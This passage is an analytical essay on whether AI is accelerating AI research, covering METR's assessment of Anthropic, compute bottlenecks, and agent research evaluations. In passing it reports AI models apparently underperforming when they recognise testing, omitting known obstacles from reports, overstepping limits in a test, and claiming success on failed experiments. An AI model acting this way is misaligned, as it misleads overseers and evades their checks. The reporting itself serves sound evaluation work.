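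Some scores may not reflect what a model can do. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. thezvi suspects that the model did worse than it could on some biology tests for that reason. If it did the same on tests of AI research, the results would understate its ability. A model that behaves more carefully than usual during a test would also look more dependable than it is at work.

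The evidence indicates that AI is clearly better at computer-based work than at physical work, with much stronger results in AI research and office tasks than in housework. It doesn't show whether AI is better at AI research or office work. Agents have impressive results in both, and the tests they do badly on tend to involve long projects or vague goals, which are common in both kinds of work.

### Why most firms still make little use of AI

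In July 2026, 22% of American firms were using AI, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey. AI companies use AI far more. By August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, therandomarchivist reports. The Census figure counts firms, while OpenAI's counts hours. The survey counts every firm that uses AI equally, whatever its size and whether one person drafts letters with a chatbot or agents do all the bookkeeping.

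The 22% reflects slow adoption as well as missing abilities, since a firm may not have connected agents to its records or decided who is responsible for errors. The price of running agents is probably not the main obstacle. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task and GPT-6.2 Sol $1.01 on a broad set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Most professionals earn more than either amount in ten minutes.

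Checking the agent's work can cost much more. Suppose a task takes an employee t minutes, an agent does it correctly with probability p, and checking takes c minutes. If the employee has to redo every failure from the beginning, delegating the task saves time only when

c < p × t

If an agent succeeds at an hour-long task 60% of the time, checking its work must take less than 36 minutes for the agent to save time. A researcher who asks for a faster program can run it and see almost immediately whether it is faster. An accountant who has to trace every number in a tax return back to a receipt may save nothing. So an agent with the same success rate in both jobs could spread quickly in research and hardly at all in accounting. An employer who rejects the agent because checking takes too long would adopt a more reliable one.

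Honest reporting matters for the same reason. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to thezvi. An employee who can't rely on the agent to mention a missing invoice has to look for it, which makes c larger. Employers also need to know that an agent won't go beyond its instructions when it gets stuck. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Such behaviour might have given a firm good reason to reject agents in July, but less reason by September.

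Firms with strong reasons to use agents, and the expertise to do so, are the best places to look for abilities that agents lack. AI companies employ accountants, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers, and OpenAI says many of its staff use GPT-6.2 Sol by default for both technical and non-technical work. If agents took over most of the research there while the finance department kept its staff, despite a serious attempt to automate its work, that would be good evidence that AI research is easier to automate.

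## How much AI speeds up AI research, and what limits the gain

AI usually speeds up individual pieces of work much more than it speeds up overall progress, because a company also has to wait for experiments, choose between ideas and find out why things failed. If agents let a researcher finish a training script in one hour instead of eight, that work goes eight times faster. Progress is twice as fast if a company's models improve as much in one year as they used to in two. Forecasts depend on this speedup in progress, but most of the figures that AI companies publish measure the speedup in work.

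### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, past data on how efficiently it trained its models, staff numbers, spending on agents and the amount of code its teams produced.

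METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The published case relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers need an index like this because no single test is useful for long. A test that was hard in 2024 may be one that every new model passes in 2026. The Epoch index combines many tests by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. In simplified form

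p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where p is the model's expected score on the test, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because each test overlaps with others in the models that have taken it, the method can put an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

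METR then compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This comparison assumes that a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down, which is hard to check. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. A large improvement then hardly changes most scores, and a model's place on the scale depends on the few tests that are still hard.

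The result also depends on which model starts the later period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If the later period starts at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of improvement rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. With so few models after the break, one unusually good model can determine the slope.

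Mythos Preview was such a model. Anthropic put it 5.8 points above the line its earlier models had followed, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. The unreleased models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump and then carried on at the old pace, as the public models alone could reasonably suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 times, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9 times.

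Other ways of analysing the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The all-developer figure may understate the change if Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. Alternatively, Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look too large. The evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is therefore fairly strong, but "twice as fast" is only the middle of a wide range.

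### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses to train models did not start growing faster, but the acceleration could still have causes besides AI, such as new training methods, better data or more researchers. METR estimates that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considers that number. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then.

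Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had recently accelerated, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these appeared in 2024, so METR's earlier comparison period already included them, and they can't by themselves explain a further acceleration after October 2025. But another such improvement, found mostly by people, could look the same on the index as a speed-up from agents.

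In September, Anthropic had said that it saw no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. This sounds like a contradiction of METR's finding, but the two are compatible. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone made progress

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast

which is less than double. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, the same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6, so Anthropic's statement could have been right or wrong. The date matters too, since one of the unreleased models finished training in September or October. Anthropic's own estimate in late September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

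METR criticized Anthropic's public August report on the risks of its models, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

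Very little of this acceleration came from agents working alone. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated the finding in his response to the study.

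So a company's progress can roughly double while people still do or direct the most important work. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking this possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A speed-up in progress is also a poor measure of how much of the job AI can do, because an assistant that finds bugs quickly can save a team months and still be unable to run a research project. But the speed-up does bring full automation sooner. Remaining obstacles that would have taken four years to overcome would take two at double the pace, provided that AI helps with them as much as with the work it already does.

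### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than increases in computing power), details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could say publicly that its conclusions depended on this evidence but could not disclose the evidence itself.

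McCandlish defended the redactions in comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. His concern is reasonable for a description of a new training method. It is less obviously so for a single number, such as how much of the acceleration came from hiring, though a competitor might learn something even from that.

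thezvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, since METR's staff changed their own minds after seeing the private data. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. A reader who can't see the data has no way of telling whether it would make the estimate of 80% firmer or weaker.

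METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for this one. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An important estimate therefore depends on the judgement of a small group that needs Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the exercise, though none of this suggests that the conclusion is wrong.

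Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

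Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, takes this to mean that the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely. By the same test, a twelvefold gain would mean that each employee does a year's work in a month. If staff were working that fast and progress only doubled, something other than their work would have to be holding progress back.

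### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Part of the difference comes from the work that agents don't speed up. Suppose that coding takes half of a research team's time and agents make it eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78 times faster

Even if coding became instant, the project would go only twice as fast. After the eightfold gain, coding takes up about 11% of the team's time, so better coding agents can save little more. The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of the team's time coding took before the gain. If it took 30%, the same gain makes the project 1.36 times as fast, and if it took 80%, 3.3 times as fast.

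Agents also help with other parts of research. OpenAI's agents monitor training runs and analyse results, so the limit of two could rise. But the calculation explains why a team can get its scripts almost immediately and still take most of a month to finish its study.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued for a larger gain based on how much code Anthropic produces. The company had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into its shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

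His figure can be higher than 1.78 because writing 8 times as much code is different from writing code 8 times faster. In the calculation above, the team does the same kind of project 1.78 times as often, so it writes only 1.78 times as much code. To write 8 times as much, researchers must have changed how they work. When code takes less time to write, they might test fifty versions of an idea instead of five, or build a tool that nobody had time for before. The extra code must be of some use to them, or they wouldn't write it.

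A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose that coding and other work matter equally, that the time spent on each stays the same, and that more code is always useful but less so as it piles up. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, 8 times as much code gives

√(8 × 1) = 2.83 times the output

The result changes surprisingly little with how easily code can replace other work. It is about 2.9 if replacement is easy (an elasticity of substitution of 2) and about 2.7 if it is hard (an elasticity of 0.5).

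The estimate's weak point is its assumption that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people used to write. Agents often write longer programs than a person would. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the simple model would give exactly 2. Some of the code may also exist only to repair or test other code that agents wrote. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate is of researchers' productivity, and progress would speed up by the same factor only if nothing else, such as computing power, ran short.

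Evidence from ordinary software development suggests that much of an increase in code may never reach users. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise in proportion. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, fit it into the existing product and judge whether it is ready.

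In the study, 2.8 times as much activity went with 1.3 times as many releases, which is roughly the fourth root of 2.8. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, 8 times as much code would give

8^0.25 = 1.7 times the output

The comparison is loose because 180% is the top of the range and a release is not a research result. An AI researcher may well also have a use for fifty versions of an experiment, while many software teams have no use for fifty versions of a program. Still, the comparison shows that Kwa's "more than 2" depends on the extra code being worth more at Anthropic than it seems to be elsewhere.

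Measuring the gain directly would be better, but this has become difficult. METR has run trials that randomly assign each of a developer's tasks to be done with or without AI. In these trials, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) says that newer models do speed developers up, but that the method no longer gives reliable figures. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. One participant told METR, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours" (METR, 2026). The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably understated the gain.

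Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how AI affected both their speed and the value of their work. By the median estimates, AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Value may have risen less because people spent the time they saved on tasks they would previously have skipped as not worth doing. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in earlier studies had judged their own productivity.

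Outside estimates for the AI companies were also modest in early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's result surprised so many forecasters because it was well above that.

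### Whether experiments set a physical limit

In the arithmetic project from the first section, an agent might write the training script in minutes, but the two models would still have to train. If training takes three days, writing the script faster doesn't shorten it. The delay is much longer for the largest training runs. If a full run takes three months and each run depends on the results of the last, a company can complete at most four a year, however many researchers it has.

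A company can partly make up for a shortage of computing power with more thought. Researchers can plan experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models, stop bad runs earlier and make the training programs more efficient. How well this works is what the elasticity of substitution measures. As Erdil and Barnett's manufacturing example showed, an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve. If researchers and computing power matter equally at the start, and computing power stays fixed, the ceiling on the speed-up is

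2^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The ceiling of about 5 at the manufacturing figure of 0.7 becomes 2 at 0.5 and 512 at 0.9. A fairly small error in σ can therefore make the difference between a modest gain and an enormous one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest one can replace the other.

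Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured computing power in the ordinary way, which means researchers and computing power replace each other easily. They then accounted for the growth of the best models, because a company with 100 times as much computing power can't run 100 times as many full-scale experiments if each has become 100 times as large. When they instead measured the number of experiments a company could run close to the size of the best models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, so in practice this means about zero, in which case extra researchers would be useless without more computing power.

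The table applies each estimate to a company that suddenly has ten times the research effort but no more computing power.

| Elasticity | Source | Speed-up in progress | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-full-scale experiments | None | None above the present pace |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 2.4 times | About 5 times |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, all computing power | 4.6 times | No ceiling |

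Whitfill and Wu's two estimates both use data from the same four companies over ten years, but they differ in which experiments they count. The bottom row is closer if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the top row is closer if important effects appear only at full scale. Which is closer probably varies by project. Researchers might be able to test a better way to sort practice problems on a small model, but the cause of a failure in a huge training run might be impossible to reproduce in one.

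METR's study is some evidence against an elasticity of zero. If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration while training compute grew no faster than before, then more research effort must have been useful without a matching increase in training compute. But training compute was still growing at its old rate, so the study doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped, or if research effort increased a hundredfold.

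METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of computing power for training or experiments, a lack of data, and limits to better algorithms. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the details, so outside economists can't use them to improve their estimates of σ.

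Agents can also help a company do more with the computing power it already has. On OpenAI's small-model test, GPT-6.2 Astra made training about 1.75 times faster. If a company could speed up its real experiments by the same amount, it could run 75% more of them on the same chips. The gain may be smaller in practice, because engineers have already given the programs that AI companies use every day much more attention than a test program. The savings are also limited because every calculation needs some computing power.

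Accountants have no comparable limit, because preparing a tax return doesn't require a three-month training run. So even if AI became able to do both jobs at the same time, output per worker might increase more at an accounting firm than at an AI company. The limit affects the order of automation only indirectly. If AI progress depends mostly on computing power, automating AI research would do less to speed up the automation of other work.

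### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Doubling the rate of progress is a one-time gain unless the rate keeps rising. For AI research to accelerate without further help, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though researchers have already used up the easiest ideas.

Economists describe this with a number often called r. It is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, that its research effort grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software, and that computing power is fixed but never becomes a bottleneck. Each doubling in efficiency then takes

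2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating until it meets some other limit. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the loop fades away even with no human researchers to slow it down.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last. At 1.2 it takes 89% as long, and at 3.6 about 61% as long. Historical data can't narrow this range much, because the companies' research staff, computing power and software efficiency all grew together.

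METR's 1.9 doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares one period with another. It would be about the same whether Anthropic had moved to a steady higher rate or its rate were still climbing. METR mentions signs that some growth rates rose further recently, and sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. But the index has only about a year of data since the break, and the AI systems that contributed to it were mostly assisting people. The condition for a self-sustaining loop concerns systems that do all the research, and nobody has observed such systems.

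Before METR published its study, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) why there was so little sign of one. In his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while scores on other tests rose. If AI were already strongly accelerating its own development, one would expect results on the research tasks to rise too.

The figures OpenAI published in November weaken this objection. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled since March, though the mix of tasks may have changed. METR's finding covers only Anthropic. Naam could still be right that the speed-up is mostly on tasks with clear goals, since METR warns that the AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check. In that case, Anthropic's progress could double on the index but increase much less in the abilities that AI research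 still lacks.

METR has also seen evidence that the AECI sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's summary in German. This can happen when a small rise in reliability makes a model much more useful. If an agent needs help on one task in ten rather than one in five, the share of tasks it completes without help has risen by only ten percentage points, but its supervisor can look after twice as many agents.

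### Measurements that would settle the question

Test scores will probably become less useful for measuring the speed-up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) described public models' AI research abilities as increasingly hard to measure. The companies' own records could provide some of the missing evidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes several metrics that companies could track, including the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to computers rather than people. If agents are replacing researchers, this share should rise as companies spend more on running agents and less on salaries. But it would also rise if a company simply bought more chips for larger training runs. To distinguish the two causes, companies would have to report the computing power used for agents, experiments and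 final training runs separately. Even METR did not get a full breakdown of computing power. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, Bot Mutiny reports.

Another proposal is to measure how researchers spend their time. This would replace the guess that coding is half the work with a measured figure, and repeating the measurement every few months would show where the remaining work is. If researchers spent most of their week waiting for experiments, the main limit would be computing power, whereas if they spent it deciding which of an agent's many results to believe, the main limit would be research judgement. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index can't distinguish the two cases, because it records who leads a task but not how long people wait between tasks.

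The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or controls that supervise them. Such incidents affect how much checking the agents need, though counting them doesn't measure speed directly. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. A company that often has to pause training will gain less from agents that work quickly.

None of these measures shows on its own what caused an acceleration. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams a new internal model a month early, or ten times the usual budget for agents, while giving every team the same computing power for experiments. After several months, it could compare how much each team had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Nobody would have to give up AI, so researchers would have less reason to avoid the trial than METR's developers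 did. Varying the computing power between other teams would give a direct estimate of the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could only infer from past spending. However, teams share code and ideas, so a discovery by one would soon help the others, and the comparison would understate the effect.

Companies could publish much of this without revealing their methods. For example, Anthropic could set its 2024 rate of algorithmic progress to 100 and report later rates on that scale, along with growth in staff and computing power. Competitors would learn how fast Anthropic was progressing, which they can already estimate from its models, but not what its researchers had changed.

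## Whether AI systems can choose and judge research

An agent could write all the code in the arithmetic project correctly and still miss the flaw in the test. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal the flaw. Catching it takes research judgement, which researchers often call taste. This is the ability to choose promising questions and experiments, drop failing ones and tell when a result is sound.

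Research judgement is harder to train than programming. In a month, a program can score more than 43,000 one-minute coding tasks one after another. A month-long project yields only one result, which doesn't show which of several hundred decisions were good. That result may also come late, since a new training method may prove useful only when somebody tries it on a much larger model. Sometimes the goal has to change too. If a team studying the order of training problems finds that order hardly matters but removing duplicates helps a lot, it should probably study duplicates instead, but an agent that has learned only to raise a fixed score has no reason to switch.

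People at AI companies still seem to choose the research direction and allocate the budget. According to *rTaste* (2026), METR looked at how four leading companies use agents and found no sign that agents did either at any of them.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In the summer of 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the main questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

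One question was whether a language model's personality can be divided into separate traits and controlled by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records, becomes much less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, additional money for AI chips, and full web access. It could start other agents to help and send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer and three outside reviewing tools. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which Kirgis and colleagues granted because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated below the acceptance standard.

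The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1.

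Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures from the logs, including poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. The agent working on the alarm tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

The agents were also uncreative when their research ran into trouble. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but didn't redesign the experiments or start again. For example, the agent working on the alarm dismissed six approaches within its first fourteen hours. It still had 110 hours before the original deadline, but kept to its plan of writing a paper about why the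 alarm couldn't work.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Both could check their budgets at any time but left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to explore for a minimum time before settling on an approach, but the agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers also ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from the conference.

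Some of these failures look much easier to fix than others. A program could enforce a page limit or prevent an agent from stopping early, but it would be harder to write a rule for when six failed attempts are enough to abandon an idea. The study's coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become stuck in their first interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused, the opposite of the first agent's mistake. It found a real dataset that had changed in the relevant way, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. But it ran experiments too small to support its conclusions, and it made no new contribution.

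Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers were coauthors of the study and knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Their rejections are still plausible, because they gave detailed reasons and the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. A more serious limitation is that no human researcher attempted either question in six days. Agents can run and rewrite things much faster than people, but the study compares six days of their work with several months of human work.

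OpenAI and Anthropic have also released several stronger models since the study. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at research engineering than at research judgement, but weaker evidence about what agents could do by November.

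### What Narayanan and Kapoor conclude

Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the study's leaders, were already known for doubting that self-improving AI would soon lead to runaway superintelligence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they expect agents to bring quick progress wherever success is easy to measure, such as making existing systems cheaper to run. They don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Even if agents learned to do open-ended research, other constraints, such as computing power or data from real-world experiments, might then limit the pace.

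They add that some limits become visible only when progress reaches them. For example, few people realized how much practice environments would matter for training until they proved useful. This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of very fast progress, but it doesn't favour any particular date, since companies may also find ways around the limits quickly.

One reader objected that the evaluation had measured the software around the model as well as the model. This software controls how an agent keeps notes, tracks time and calls in reviewers, so improving it might remove several of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results in different software, which weakens this objection, though Kirgis and colleagues had spent less time adapting that software. They had also asked Fable 5 to improve the original software after a trial run, and it made sweeping changes based on a single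 case, much the same error of judgement as the agents had made in their research.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a more fundamental objection, that AI progress may not depend on the skills they tested. A company might automate its research by having agents make thousands of measurable improvements, without any agent ever writing a good conference paper. In that case, the agents' failure at open-ended research would matter much less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

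### Agents that did produce research

Before the shadow evaluations, a paper written by an AI system had already passed peer review, though at an easier venue. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, and then writes and reviews the paper. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. Lu and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

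The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three typical submissions each have a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.3^3 = 97%

One success out of three shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers were as good as the average human submission. Lu and colleagues changed nothing in the papers, but they picked out the most promising results at every stage. This means people made some of the choices about which ideas to pursue, which are a large part of research judgement. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, the standard the shadow evaluations later used.

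Other attempts with models from 2025 went worse. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report that three of their four projects failed. In one, training took so long that the agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one. The models also tended to claim success when an experiment had plainly failed. The agents in the shadow evaluations did nearly the opposite and gave up their ambitious claims too easily. Both faults might come partly from a gap in training data, because researchers seldom publish why an obvious approach didn't work. AI companies' private records of failed experiments could help fill that gap.

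Agents have done better on research problems with a fixed score. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked in parallel on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. People supplied the question and the measure of success, the strong model's performance after training. The agents found training methods that beat the human results, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the comparison with humans was limited. This was useful research that took more than routine programming, but the agents didn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking or whether the score measured the right thing.

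### What TasteVal measures

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the test that influenced Clark's forecast in October, measures one part of research judgement. It separates judgement from programming by splitting the work between a researcher, which can be a model or a human expert, and a coding agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The researcher describes an experiment in words, the agent runs it and reports the result, and the researcher decides what to try next. They continue until they have used 40 hours on one AI chip or 120 hours have passed.

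The eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The experts had no AI help in planning experiments or interpreting the results.

One measure, the compute multiplier, compares how quickly the expert and the model reach the same score:

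compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs / chip hours the model needs

If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the expert's final result, Jaffe and Sherburn measure how long the expert took to pass the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert would have needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

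Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for the best models of their time doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0).

The other measure, the performance multiplier, ignores speed and compares only the final results:

performance multiplier = (model's score − weak solution's score) / (expert's score − weak solution's score)

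The weak solution is one that any serious attempt should beat. This multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of acceleration.

The two trends can differ this much because improvements usually get harder to find as a project goes on. Suppose an expert reaches half of their final score after 4 hours, 90% after 20 and all of it after 40. A model that ends at 50% of the expert's final score has a compute multiplier of 4/40 = 0.1. The multiplier is 0.5 for a model that ends at 90% and 1 for a model that ends at 100%. Going from 90% to 100% raises the final score by a ninth but doubles the compute multiplier.

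Steady gains in models' final scores can therefore produce accelerating growth in the compute multiplier as the models approach the expert's level. This could explain part of the acceleration since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the closest of three reference points by release date, which may reduce this effect without removing it.

If both trends continued for a year, the best model would reach a given result with a sixteenth of the chip time, but its final results would be only about 1.8 times as good. The saving would be very valuable to a company short of computing power, since it could run many more projects on the same chips. The quality of the final results matters more if the aim is to find something that human experts haven't.

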